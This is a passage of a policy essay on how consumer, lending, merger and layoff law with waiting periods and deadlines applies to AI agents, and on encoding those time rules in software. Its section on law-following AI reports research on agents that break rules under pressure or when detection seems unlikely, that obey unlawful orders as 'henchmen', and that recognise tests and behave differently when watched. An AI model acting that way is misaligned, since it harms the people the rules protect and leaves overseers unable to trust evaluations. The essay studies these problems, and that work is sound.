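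In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the act but argues more broadly that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. That objection seems to apply to the choice between three levels of autonomy, because consumers make it on first use, when they know least about how the agent behaves, and most will want to get past the settings page. It applies less to the duty to confirm conflicted purchases, which does not depend on the level the consumer chose.

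### Building the duties into the transaction

Busch had set out a more ambitious idea four months earlier, in a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* starts from the point that EU consumer law assumes, without stating it, that a human being makes the decision to buy. Disclosure rules reflect the limits of human attention, which don't constrain an agent reading forty pages of terms. Many other rules assume that somebody is looking at a screen. Busch argues that complying with such rules becomes "structurally impossible" when agents deal with shops through direct data links. For example, displaying the withdrawal function prominently has no effect on software that never loads the page.

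Busch wants lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid, and then to move to "compliance by protocol". Firms would write the duties on information, consent and redress into the protocol, the agreed format in which an agent and a shop exchange messages. This would make compliance largely self-enforcing.

A purchasing protocol might require the shop's reply to an agent's enquiry to include fields for the price, whether the buyer can withdraw, for how long, who pays for the return, and which exception applies if she can't. An order for digital content would need a separate field for her consent to lose the right to withdraw, and the protocol could accept that field only with an approval from her phone. Withdrawal would be a standard message that produces a dated receipt. A shop that left out the withdrawal terms could not complete the sale, so regulators would not have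 to find the omission afterwards.

This would remove much of sellers' doubt about what counts as valid consent from an agent. It would also keep the agent from choosing the engraved mug without noticing that engraving removes the right to withdraw. But a protocol can prove that the agent received the withdrawal terms even if the principal never saw them. DECO asks for explicit consent mechanisms and for clearer, stronger rules instead of deregulation. A protocol would meet that demand only if some of its fields required a person's input, and every such field slows down the purchase she wanted to delegate.

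Some of the exceptions are also hard to turn into fields. Whether goods are "clearly personalised" is a matter of judgement, and the shop that fills in the field benefits if the answer is yes. The protocol would prevent omissions but would not detect false entries, so disputes about accuracy would remain as they are now.

Lawmakers must also decide how closely the law should follow one technical design. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write that careful thought is still needed on whether the act respects technological neutrality (the principle that rules should not favour one technology over another) and whether it protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. A legal duty tied to today's message formats would raise serious concerns about neutrality, far more than a duty to achieve a result,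 such as a dated receipt for every withdrawal.

CERRE accepts that early rules may misjudge a technology that is still changing, but considers late rules the greater danger now. The EU's laws on large platforms arrived after a few companies already dominated, when intervention had become difficult and costly. The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but it also suggests a problem with the remedy. Large platforms and payment firms are best placed to write a protocol for agents, and if they write it, they will decide how easy it is to send the message that cancels a sale.

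### What effortless withdrawal costs

Protocols and withdrawal buttons make cancelling easier, and each cancellation costs the seller money. In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011) model the right as a trade-off between what the buyer learns by having the goods at home and the value the goods lose in that time, which the seller has to absorb. They conclude that the right has a plausible economic basis, at least as a default rule that the parties can change by agreement. American law mostly lacks such a right, yet American shops often promise one, which suggests that many buyers find it worth paying for.

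On this account, the right of withdrawal is an option to return the goods, which the buyer acquires with the purchase. Using it means paying return postage and making the effort to find the order, print a label and go to the post office. An agent that arranges a courier collection can remove nearly all of that effort.

In an invented example, a shop sells 1,000 lamps at €60 each, delivery included. Each lamp costs the shop €50 plus €5 for delivery, so the shop makes €5 on each one the buyer keeps. A returned lamp is worth only €35 to the shop, so each return leaves it €25 worse off than if the buyer had kept the lamp. Once the lamps are in people's homes, 800 buyers value theirs at €80, 120 are mildly disappointed and value theirs at €45, and 80 dislike theirs and value them at €5. Return postage is €5, and a buyer who handles the return herself would pay €15 to avoid the trouble.

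| | Buyers return lamps themselves | Agents return lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's cost of returning | €20 | €5 |
| A buyer returns the lamp if she values it below | €40 | €55 |
| Returns | 80 | 200 |
| Cost of returns to the shop | €2,000 | €5,000 |
| Shop's profit on 1,000 orders | €3,000 | €0 |
| Price that would restore a profit of €3,000 | €60 | €63.75 |

The trouble of returning a lamp, equivalent to €15, had kept the 120 mildly disappointed buyers from sending theirs back. Nobody chose to charge buyers that €15 for the option to return a lamp, just as nobody chose wages as the limit on debt collectors' calls, but the shop's prices depended on it. Without it, each of the 800 satisfied customers pays €3.75 more.

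Some of the change is a real gain, because the 80 people who disliked their lamps save €15 of trouble each, or €1,200 in all. The other 120 returns waste €15 each, or €1,800 in all, because each moves a lamp from somebody who values it at €45 to a shop for which it is worth €35, and uses €5 of postage. The net loss is €600, but there would be a net gain if fewer buyers were mildly disappointed and more hated the lamp. The size of the effect in real markets depends on how many people now keep things they would rather return, and therefore on how often they use cooling-off rights.

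Agents might also prevent disappointments by choosing better. In this example the shop breaks even on the change if returns fall back to 80, so agents would have to prevent 120 of the 200 bad purchases. That may be realistic for some goods. In an earlier working-paper version of the article, Posner and Ben-Shahar (2010) find an early form of the right in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, an American case about software whose licence terms were inside the box. The buyer could read the terms only after paying, and could return the software if he objected to them. An agent can read terms before it buys, so its principal has less need of the option to return goods for that reason, though the agent can't tell her whether the lamp's light is pleasant to read by.

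An agent could use the option in ways that few people would bother with by hand. Suppose the lamp's price drops to €50 in the second week. An agent that checks every day could order another at €50, withdraw from the first purchase and leave its principal €5 better off after postage. The shop loses the €10 difference and pays €5 for a second delivery, even if the first box comes back unopened. An agent could also order three different lamps, let its principal keep the one she likes and return the others. The shop earns €5 on the lamp she keeps and loses €20 on each of the two returned opened. The directive doesn't require a reason for withdrawing, so neither tactic is an obvious breach.

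European sellers have few ways to charge consumers for the right to withdraw from a purchase. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, consumers cannot waive the right in advance, except where the directive itself provides for its loss. A shop therefore can't offer a lamp at €60 with the right and €57 without it, although agents would be good at choosing between the two for each purchase. The shop also can't charge a restocking fee or deduct from the refund for ordinary testing.

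A shop might try to keep agents out. In the United States, Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, but an appeals court vacated it about three months before the Commission's proposal. According to Legal 500, the court held on the evidence before it that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud statute. The ruling does not bind European courts, and it leaves open other legal grounds for exclusion.

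The remaining option for shops that pay return postage voluntarily is to stop, since the directive lets sellers leave that cost to the consumer. This would discourage agents from returning cheap goods for small gains, but it would also charge €5 to a customer who bought the wrong lamp without using an agent.

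## Whether the agent itself should be required to wait

A borrower signs a home loan on Monday. On Tuesday a branch manager tells the bank's loan agent to send the money immediately, to help meet the month's sales target. If the agent does so, the bank breaks the federal three-day rule, but the agent doesn't, because it has no legal duties. The law could simply hold the bank responsible, or it could also require the bank to use an agent that would refuse the manager's instruction. Some lawmakers would go further and bar software from making certain decisions, while some scholars want software to make more decisions.

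### Agents that refuse unlawful instructions

The most developed case for refusal comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*. Their argument runs in six steps:

1. People use computers to commit crimes and other legal wrongs, so an agent that can do anything a person does at a computer could cause the same harm.
2. An agent that is only loyal will break the law when this helps its principal and detection seems unlikely. They call such a system an "AI henchman".
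3. Human agents owe obedience only to lawful instructions, and an order does not excuse them from personal liability. A principal who replaces them with henchmen removes a safeguard on which the law relied.
4. AI models can already read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language, so programmers don't have to translate every law into code.
5. People design agents, so the law can regulate the design as well as punish the results, much as a speed bump slows drivers without a fine.
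6. The law should therefore impose duties on agents directly, and require the people who develop or use them to make sure that they comply, at least where the stakes are high.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the third step deliberately relies on orthodox agency law. This step matters most for the branch manager's instruction. A human loan officer might refuse because she could lose her job, or she might quietly put the file aside until Friday. An AI henchman has no job to lose and would consider only the bank's risk. That risk is small, because the borrower is pleased to have the money early and nobody else is likely to compare the dates. A law-following agent would refuse to pay on Tuesday and could offer to schedule the payment for Friday.

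Waiting periods also avoid one of the proposal's harder problems. Because many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, O'Keefe and colleagues have to consider how a court could attribute knowledge or intention to software. That question doesn't arise under the three-day rule, which depends on when the money went out.

Requiring agents to refuse unlawful acts works less well for deadlines than for waiting periods. If a government records office tells its agent to leave an awkward request unanswered, the agent has no act to refuse. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses a broader idea, "legal alignment", which includes carrying out positive legal obligations. But an agent that answered the request against instructions would take over the office's decision. A more modest duty would be to warn a responsible official that the deadline is close, and to refuse to record the unanswered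 request as answered.

O'Keefe and colleagues put the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law ahead of "more niche areas of law", and do not claim that agents must obey every law perfectly. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and are unsure when private firms should face the same requirement. Their paper therefore doesn't establish that a private bank's agent must observe a three-day wait, which looks like a niche rule. But their main worry about including minor laws is the burden, which is small here because the agent only has to compare two dates.

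Some evidence suggests that agents will not reliably wait on their own. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that compliance depends on the model, the wording of the regulation and the pressure on the agent. Some of its prompts stated that the rules were enforced by random audit and that an agent was unlikely to be caught. Employees could push compliant agents into breaking a rule, and could also get non-compliant agents to comply. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put task performance ahead of legal limits.

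An agent can also break a rule when nobody has asked it to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests for this with harmless requests; "Pay out this loan" would be an example. It has 60 requests, expanded to 600 by rewording, in six areas that include competition and consumer protection. It checks the agent's first actions against a fixed list.

Kolt reports that researchers have also built tests for "gun jumping", which means completing a merger or taking control of the other company before the waiting period ends. He says that telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes helps. But he warns that agents often recognise a test and behave differently, so a bank that has watched its agent wait correctly through ten trial loans can't be certain it will wait on a real one. This is a reason to enforce the waiting period in a separate component that does not depend on the agent's willingness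 to comply.

For now, the provider largely decides whether an agent refuses. Kolt notes that compliance with the law is not among the "hard constraints" in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. He suggests that lawmakers could require such documents to steer agents towards compliance more explicitly.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that following laws written for people could limit the speed and scale of AI systems, giving people a better chance to monitor them and step in. That works where the law requires a wait, but not for debt-collection calls, where an agent that obeys the law could still make the maximum number of calls allowed each week to every debtor.

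### Leaving it to liability

The bank is liable for a breach whatever kind of agent it used, so one could argue that the law need not also require the agent to wait. A bank that expects to pay for a breach will find its own way to hold the money until Friday, whether with a better agent, a simple calendar program or a clerk. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that some participants thought liability rules adapted from those for employers and corporations could give private firms adequate incentives.

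This argument is persuasive for the pre-merger wait. The authorities know which companies are merging and when the wait began, and they are very unlikely to miss the completion of a large merger. A company that completes early owes a civil penalty for each day of the violation, so companies have a strong reason to make their software wait.

Liability deters less when the payment only returns what the wrongdoer saved. Suppose an employer closes a plant and dismisses 200 workers on 10 days' notice instead of the required 60. The missing 50 days include about 36 working days, so at $200 a day the employer saves $7,200 per worker, or $1.44 million in total. Under the US layoff statute, it owes the workers back pay and benefits for the missing notice. If the chance that they successfully claim the pay is 60%, the expected cost is $864,000, which leaves the employer $576,000 ahead on average. A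 further civil penalty of up to $500 a day would add at most $25,000. A human personnel manager might be ashamed to recommend this, but an AI agent that served the employer without regard for the law would recommend it because it saves money.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that having to pay damages afterward may not deter breaches, because breaches can be hard to detect, causation can be hard to prove, some companies could not pay a judgment, and governments have immunities. Government immunity is especially relevant to deadlines. For example, a US agency that misses its deadline for a records request owes the requester no damages for the delay.

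Insurance may weaken the incentive further. When a company insures itself against claims over its agents, liability improves its conduct only if the insurer prices the risk accurately or helps reduce it. Sceptics at the workshop pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance does not seem to have improved practice much.

Liability can also fall on a company that knows the rule but not how the software applies it. The bank, for example, may not know how its provider's agent counts public holidays in the three-day wait. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents worsen such information gaps between the companies that build models, those that turn them into products and those that use them. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and many agents may fall outside that class. Lawmakers have also postponed those duties to December 2027 or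 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following agents as a complement to liability, which seems right for deadlines and waiting periods. Liability alone is enough when a breach is visible and the penalty exceeds the gain. When either condition fails, it helps to also require the principal to use an agent that waits. The principal should remain liable even if its agent ought to have refused to act.

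### Reserving decisions for people, or for machines

Some laws and bills require a person to make certain decisions. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) describes several of them critically. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. A 2023 bill in New York would have required a human to make the final decision in hiring. California's legislature twice voted to require human safety operators in self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both bills.

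Rules that require a human decision do more to protect the reviewer's judgement than to give applicants time to respond. A recruiter who approves one of an agent's rejections every twelve seconds gets through 300 an hour. Each approval may count as a human decision, if a poor one, but it doesn't give the applicant an extra day to correct her background report. She would have time to do that if the agent held the rejection for five days.

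Reserving a step for people does make sense when it means giving up a delay, as when a borrower waives one in an emergency or a buyer agrees to lose her right to withdraw. The agent can then safely do the rest at full speed. This restriction is much narrower than keeping agents out of lending or shopping.

Lobel, by contrast, argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people, and she would sometimes prohibit human intervention. As a precedent, she cites aviation rules that let aircraft fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She complains that lawmakers judge AI by its failures in absolute terms when they should compare it with the people it would replace, on measures such as accuracy, consistency, safety and speed.

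Lobel's essay is about who should decide. It does not discuss statutory waiting periods or argue for abolishing old delays. But her reasoning applies to delays that exist only because officials work slowly. She wants agencies to adopt rules that require the use of automation to scan government documents and make them searchable. If that worked well, Congress could reasonably give agencies less than twenty working days to answer a records request, and the requester would benefit.

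The same reasoning gives little support for shortening a layoff notice. Lobel's comparison starts from the outcome the law is meant to produce, and a layoff notice is meant to give workers time to prepare. Her approach supports tighter deadlines for offices that adopt good software, but it offers a much weaker case against waiting periods that protect someone else.

### Objections to an agent that waits

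Time rules are clearer than most law, but terms such as "reasonable time" still need judgement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict how a court would rule, without assuming it could hide evidence or bribe the judge. They admit that this is difficult for rules that are unlikely to reach a court. With waiting periods, the agent can often just wait longer. A loan agent that can't tell whether a holiday counts toward the period can pay out the loan a day later, and the borrower waits one more day. With deadlines, it is usually safer to act early.

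Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. A provider's error would spread the same way. If its agent counted a holiday as a business day, every bank using that agent would pay out a day early.

**Conflicts between jurisdictions.** Kolt and colleagues explain that the applicable law might be that of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. An agent can often comply with every country's time rules without deciding which law applies. If one country gives buyers 14 days to cancel and another gives 30, a seller's agent that allows 30 satisfies both. If a merger needs clearance in four countries, the agent waits until all four have given it. The laws conflict when one law's deadline falls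 within another's waiting period, for instance if one country requires a company to delete a customer's file within 30 days and another forbids deletion for 60. The agent should then stop and ask a lawyer.

Many waiting periods already have exceptions for emergencies, which a law-following agent could apply, but the person claiming an exception is usually the one who wants the wait to end. If the agent accepts every claim, it provides no protection, but if it demands strict proof, it may keep money from a family with no heating. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that agents should "never" take an action they predict may be unlawful, at least under some laws. For a waiting period, it seems safer to leave that discretion to a named employee who can approve the exception and answer for it. Referring the decision to that employee may take an hour, which matters little when the wait is three days but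 could matter a great deal in a hospital.

**Loyalty to the principal.** A bank pays for an agent to carry out its instructions, and may resent one that enforces federal law against it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that principals were never entitled to obedience in unlawful acts, so the bank loses nothing it had a right to. But they accept that there may be a market for henchmen, agents that obey unlawful instructions, and a provider whose agent refuses may lose customers to one whose agent complies. This is a good reason to bind all providers rather than rely on voluntary restraint.

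A related complaint at the workshop was that giving agents duties could draw attention away from the companies that develop them. The proposal would address this by also requiring developers and principals to make sure that their agents follow the law. Some participants also thought that a fair hearing on whether an agent had broken its duty might require giving it procedural rights, such as a right to appeal. A legislator who wants only to enforce a waiting period can avoid that problem by regulating the product and the company.

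The three-day right to cancel does not cover a loan used to buy the home. An agent that applied the wait to every mortgage would withhold the loan money on the day of the purchase, and the buyer could lose the house. Providers should therefore test agents on exempt transactions as well as on those the rule covers.

More broadly, O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. They also note that automated monitoring could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. These concerns seem less serious for a fixed wait that protects a borrower than for a speed limit that most drivers exceed slightly.

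### Whose time the delay protects

When software acts for one or both sides, one way to judge whether a delay still makes sense is to ask who it is meant to give time to. If it gives time to an authority or another person, the speed of the agent that has to wait is irrelevant. If it gives time to the person the agent acts for, the agent may help her use that time but should not give it up without her consent.

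The pre-merger wait gives the authority time to investigate. The companies' agents may prepare the filings in an afternoon, but this only starts the thirty-day wait sooner and doesn't shorten it. If the authority asks for more documents, the wait normally runs until thirty days after the companies have supplied them. Collecting the documents often takes months, so agents that did it in a week would speed up the merger without reducing the investigators' time. If the authority's own software helps it read the documents faster, the authority can end the wait early under the existing statute, though it may still need time to talk to customers and competitors.

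The companies also have to control what their agents do in the meantime. Suppose a purchasing agent is told to prepare the two businesses to operate as one. In the second week, it starts sending the target company's orders to the buyer's suppliers and matching the two price lists. This could well be gun jumping, even though the merger has not formally closed. An agent given only the closing date would miss this risk, so it also needs to be told which preparations are allowed.

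The layoff notice gives the workers time, and to some extent also the town and the state office that must help them. An agent should send the notice as soon as the employer has decided on the layoffs, and should not carry out the dismissals until the sixty days have passed or a person has confirmed that an exception applies. The workers may have agents that can send 200 job applications overnight, but the workers themselves would still have to attend interviews, retrain or move their families, so faster applications are a weak reason to shorten the notice.

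It is harder to decide what the agent should do if the employer wants to close now and pay for the missing days. Under the statute, an employer "shall not order" the layoff until the period ends, but federal courts cannot use the statute to stop a layoff. An agent that refused outright would impose a restriction that Congress did not let those courts impose. A sensible compromise is for the agent to hold the dismissals until an executive confirms in writing that the company will pay the workers in full for the missing days. The money supports the workers while they look for jobs, but it does not help the town plan for the layoff.

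The fourteen-day right to withdraw from an online purchase gives the buyer time to decide, so a rule that made her agent wait before buying would burden the person the right is meant to help. Her agent can help her use that time by checking the goods against the order and reminding her on the tenth day that four remain. She could lose all fourteen days if it doesn't tell her about a purchase, so it should have to report each one promptly, with the date on which her right ends. Because the time is hers, the seller's agent should not argue that fourteen days are too many for a buyer whose software read the terms in a second.

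The test is less clear when one delay protects several people. The three-day wait on a home loan also protects a spouse who co-owns the house and may know less about the loan. An agent that treated the wait as the borrower's alone could give up the spouse's time as well. Handgun waiting periods protect both the buyer and anyone the buyer might shoot. The possible victim can't consent to a shorter wait, so the buyer's consent should not be enough.

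Rate limits, such as the one on debt-collection calls, raise another difficulty. That limit protects the debtor's peace. If her own agent answers all seven calls allowed in a week and gives her a one-line summary, the calls take almost none of her time, and it is hard to say whether a collector's agent should be free to make seventy. She might not care, or she might be paying for the software that screens them. If the limit covered only debtors without such software, their protection would depend on the collector's guess about whether a person or software would answer.

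Other rules have more than one plausible purpose, or a purpose that nobody recorded, and reasonable people will disagree about whose time they protect. That is a good reason to leave the test to legislators, regulators and the people who build agents. An agent that applied the test during a transaction could conclude on the twentieth day that the merger authority must have finished reading, and complete the deal before the waiting period ended.

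## Writing a time rule so that software can check it

A homeowner borrows against her house and signs on Wednesday 23 December 2026. She may cancel until midnight of the third business day, and the bank's agent has to work out when it may send the money. Her right to cancel lasts until midnight at the end of Monday the 28th, and the bank may have to hold the money for a while after that. Adding three to the date gives Saturday the 26th, which is too early, and skipping the weekend and Christmas Day gives Tuesday the 29th, which is too late. An agent that is told to wait three days and pays on Sunday the 27th breaks the rule.

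### Seven entries for each rule

A lawyer and a programmer should agree on seven entries before anyone writes code. The table shows them for the home loan and for a request for US government records.

| Entry | Home loan (waiting period) | Records request (deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger event | The last of three: signing, delivery of the cost disclosures, delivery of the notice of the right to cancel | The agency receives the request |
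| Actor | The bank, and anyone paying on its behalf | The agency |
| Act | Paying out money, except into escrow | Deciding whether to release the records |
| Length | Three business days, and until the bank is reasonably satisfied that nobody has cancelled | 20 working days |
| Calendar | Every day except Sundays and federal holidays | Monday to Friday, except federal holidays |
| Exceptions | Emergency waiver; exempt loans | 30 working days in unusual circumstances |
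| After a breach | If the borrower cancels, she may keep the money until the bank has refunded her charges and released its claim on the house | The agency must still answer, and the requester may sue |

The trigger event for the loan is easy to get wrong because, under the rule in the eCFR, every co-owner who is entitled to cancel must receive the notice. If the borrower gets hers at signing but her husband, who owns half the house, gets his only on Monday 28 December, the cancellation period ends at midnight on Thursday 31 December. Software can't calculate that deadline from a database that stores only the signing date.

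The prohibited act needs a narrow definition. During the wait, the bank may prepare the cheque, register its claim on the house and charge interest. It may also pay the money into escrow, where a third party holds it, but it may not name the borrower as her own escrow agent. Freezing the whole file would delay lawful work, so the software should block only the payment to the borrower, including any payment the bank makes through somebody else.

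Exceptions can have their own exceptions. A borrower has no right to cancel a loan to buy a home, but she can cancel a bridge loan secured on her current home, even if she uses the money to buy the next one. The program therefore needs data on both the purpose of the loan and the house that secures it. For the emergency waiver, the program can check for a date and the signature of everyone entitled to cancel, but a person should judge whether the emergency is real.

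An AI model can draft these entries and read the dates off the documents. Ordinary code should do the counting, because it gives the same answer every time and a lawyer can check it once. The code should calculate the deadline from the rule, not copy it from a letter. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) cites the US case *Bowles v. Russell*, in which a court told a man he had 17 days to appeal when the rules allowed 14. He filed after the 14 days but within the 17, and lost his appeal because it was late. If an official letter gives a different deadline from the agent's own count, the agent should meet the earlier one and tell somebody about the discrepancy.

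### Which days count

Regulation Z, the set of federal rules that contains the right to cancel, has two definitions of a business day. The general one covers days when the lender's offices are open to the public for substantially all of their business. The CFPB's *Impact of the 2021 Juneteenth Holiday on Certain Closed-End Mortgage Requirements* (2021) explains that, for the right to cancel, every calendar day counts except Sundays and the public holidays listed in a federal statute. The three business days for the December loan are therefore Thursday the 24th, Saturday the 26th and Monday the 28th. A programmer who searched the same title of federal regulations for "business day" might use the definition in eCFR's *§ 1272.1 Definitions*, which belongs to a different rule and excludes Saturdays, and would then end the count on the 29th.

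A program that counts Monday to Friday and has no list of holidays also arrives at the 28th, but only because wrongly counting Christmas Day offsets wrongly skipping Saturday. For a loan signed on Tuesday 24 November 2026, it would count Wednesday, Thanksgiving Day and Friday and release the money on Saturday morning, although the borrower could cancel until midnight that night. Test dates should therefore include holidays that fall on different days of the week.

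Holidays that fall on a Saturday cause a different mistake. In 2026, federal offices observed Independence Day on Friday 3 July because the 4th was a Saturday. ABA Banking Journal's *Is July 3 a business day for right of rescission purposes?* (2026) told banks that the Friday still counted as a business day. For a loan signed on Wednesday 1 July, the rescission period therefore ended on Monday the 6th. Software that skipped both the 3rd and the 4th would have ended it on Tuesday the 7th, which the law permits because a lender may always allow more time.

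The list of holidays can also change during a wait. On 17 June 2021 the president signed a law that immediately made Juneteenth, 19 June, a federal holiday, when some borrowers were already partway through their three-day cancellation period. The CFPB ruled that the list in force when a period began applies to the whole period. A borrower whose period began on Wednesday 16 June could cancel until Saturday the 19th, but if the period began on Friday the 18th, that Saturday did not count. The program therefore needs dated versions of its holiday list. The ruling came out eight weeks after lenders needed it, which is a good reason to let a named person override the calendar to lengthen a wait.

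After the correct midnight has passed, the bank must still be "reasonably satisfied" that nobody has cancelled. A cancellation by post takes effect when the borrower mails it, so a letter posted at nine on Monday evening is in time even if it doesn't reach the bank until Thursday. Under the official commentary in the eCFR, the bank can either allow a reasonable time for the post to arrive or get a written statement from the borrower that she has not cancelled. Statements are much easier for software to check, because it only has to confirm that it has one from each person who could cancel, including any co-owners. It should reject any statement signed before the period ended, since a borrower who signs on Monday morning can still change her mind that afternoon.

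The bank also has a deadline. It must return her money and begin releasing its claim on the house within twenty calendar days of receiving the cancellation letter, so the record of a cancellation needs both the date the letter was posted and the date it arrived.

### Fourteen days that end on Christmas Day

A European has fourteen days to withdraw from an online purchase. Weekends and holidays count toward the fourteen days, but the period can't end on one. The counting method comes from EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), which supplies default rules for periods in EU legislation, and the recitals of the Consumer Rights Directive adopt it.

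Suppose a courier delivers a coat on Friday 11 December 2026. The day of delivery doesn't count, so Saturday the 12th is day one and Friday the 25th is day fourteen. The 25th is a public holiday, so the period runs to the end of the next working day. The 26th and 27th are a weekend, so the buyer has until the end of Monday 28 December, or longer if that Monday is a public holiday in her country.

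The American borrower's period ends on the same Monday, but it is counted differently. The American count skips Sundays and holidays and can end on a Saturday, while the European count includes every day after the first and adjusts only the end date. A programmer who wrote one function for both and tested it on these two cases could easily miss the mistake.

The relevant holidays are those of the country "in which action is to be taken", which for a withdrawal is presumably the country the buyer sends it from. If day fourteen is Monday 26 October 2026, Austria's national day, a buyer in Vienna has until Tuesday, but a buyer in Lisbon has only until Monday. The extension doesn't apply to periods counted backwards. If an EU rule requires a company to file a document fourteen days before a hearing on Friday 8 January 2027, the last day is Christmas Day and the deadline doesn't move, so the company's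 agent should file by 24 December.

When a period is set in hours, the hour in which the event happens doesn't count. If a monitoring agent reports a data breach at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the period starts with that report, the 72 hours end at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, an hour later than simple addition gives. The regulation also requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days, but its wording doesn't make clear whether this applies to periods set in hours. A programmer shouldn't settle that question alone, and doesn't need to if the agent meets the earlier deadline.

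Britain kept *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) in its own law after leaving the EU, but added that the counting rules apply "unless the contrary intention appears". A calendar written in code therefore needs to specify a jurisdiction and a version, as well as a list of holidays.

### Months and leap years

A period counted in days has one end date once everybody agrees on the calendar, but a period counted in months or years can have two. Monat and colleagues use the example of an American tax rule that gives a widow a larger exemption if she sells the family home within two years of her husband's death. If he died on 29 February 2004, the two years could end on 28 February or 1 March 2006. Java's standard date library returns 28 February without any warning, while the "date" program in the widely used GNU Coreutils returns 1 March.

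In a year without a leap day, Coreutils adds a month to 31 January and gets 3 March, but adds a month to 1 February and gets 1 March, so the period that starts later ends earlier. In the spreadsheets tested, one function adds eighteen years to 29 February 2004 and gets 28 February 2022, while another counts only seventeen full years between those dates. Adding months one at a time can also give a different date from adding them all at once. Two months after 31 March is 31 May, but an agent that moves a renewal date forward one month at a time, rounding down, gets 30 April and then 30 May.

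Sometimes the law specifies which way to round. French civil procedure and the EU regulation both round down to the last day of the month. (The paper cites the regulation as treating a month as thirty days, but that rule applies only to parts of months.) Where the law doesn't specify a direction, choosing one is a legal interpretation that somebody could challenge in court. The researchers' date library therefore stops with an error by default until a programmer specifies the rounding, ideally with a legal reason.

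They also built a tool that finds these ambiguities before the program runs. It evaluates each calculation twice, once rounding up and once rounding down, and checks whether the final result differs. It reasons about whole ranges of dates rather than trying them one by one. Many ambiguities are harmless. If a rule depends on whether a date plus one month falls on or before 15 March, rounding to 28 February or 1 March gives the same answer.

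Some one-day differences in rounding grow into larger ones. One calculation in the French housing benefit rules adds two years to a date of birth and uses the first day of the resulting month as a limit. For somebody born on 29 February, that date does not exist two years later, so it has to be rounded to 28 February or 1 March. The limit is then either 1 February or 1 March, which changes the answer for all of February.

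The researchers ran the tool on a program for those benefits, about 20,000 lines long including the text of the law. It found two problems automatically and sixteen more after they extracted some durations by hand. Ten of the sixteen could arise only on dates before 2023. The remaining problems affect few people, but software that handles every claim would make the same mistake for every person affected.

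When a time rule for benefits is ambiguous, Monat and colleagues suggest calculating both ways and giving the claimant the better result. An agent can also calculate both dates, then use the later one for a waiting period and the earlier one for a deadline.

### The rule as a formula

Once the calendar code has worked out the length of the period, the rule itself is short. Temporal logic adds operators about time to ordinary logic, and its metric version attaches lengths to them. Here G means "at every moment", F≤d means "at some moment within the next d", O≥w means "at some moment at least w ago", and the arrow means "if … then". The waiting period and the deadline become:

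`G (pay → O≥w ready)`

`G (request → F≤d answer)`

In words, the bank pays only after at least w has passed since the last of the three trigger events, and every request gets an answer within d of arriving.

The formula above checks backwards from the payment, so it catches a bank that paid on the day of signing and never delivered the notice. Writing the waiting period forwards, as "after the trigger event, no payment for w", may seem more natural, but this bank would satisfy that version because the trigger event never occurred.

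The value of w differs from loan to loan. For one signed at 10 a.m. on 23 December 2026 it is 134 hours, and for one signed at the same time a week earlier it is 86. The complete home loan rule also needs the co-owners' statements and the emergency waiver:

`G (pay → ((O≥w ready and statements) or waiver))`

Software can test this at the time of payment using past records. The deadline formula depends on what happens after the request arrives, so it can't be tested at that point and requires continued monitoring.

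Both formulas are simplest if time moves in steps, such as minutes or days. Dignum and Kuiper (1998) found in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic* that continuous time causes several problems that the definitions for stepped time cannot solve. Legal rules rarely require continuous time, since they set periods in days or hours.

### Whether a missed duty continues

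Once the agency has missed its deadline, the deadline formula is false and stays false whatever the agency does next, so it gives an agent little help in deciding whether to send the answer late. Deontic logics, which deal with obligation and permission, can help here. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) is part of a line of work that combined them with temporal logic, so that a violation occurs if the deadline arrives before the required act.

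In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (2007), Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues objected that this account does not cover what happens after a missed deadline. A customer who misses the thirty-day deadline for paying an invoice still has to pay, but a baker who misses the wedding should not deliver the cake the next morning. In their notation, the baker's duty ends with the wedding, while the customer's duty begins when the invoice arrives and has no end date. One rule ends the customer's duty when he pays, and another records a violation if the duty is still in force on day 31.

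One classification divides deadlines by whether the duty persists after the deadline, whether somebody has to do something once or keep something true throughout, whether the rule is an obligation or a permission, and whether a breach carries an explicit sanction. In this classification, nine of the sixteen possible combinations make sense. One that doesn't is a duty to keep something true until a certain date that continues after that date.

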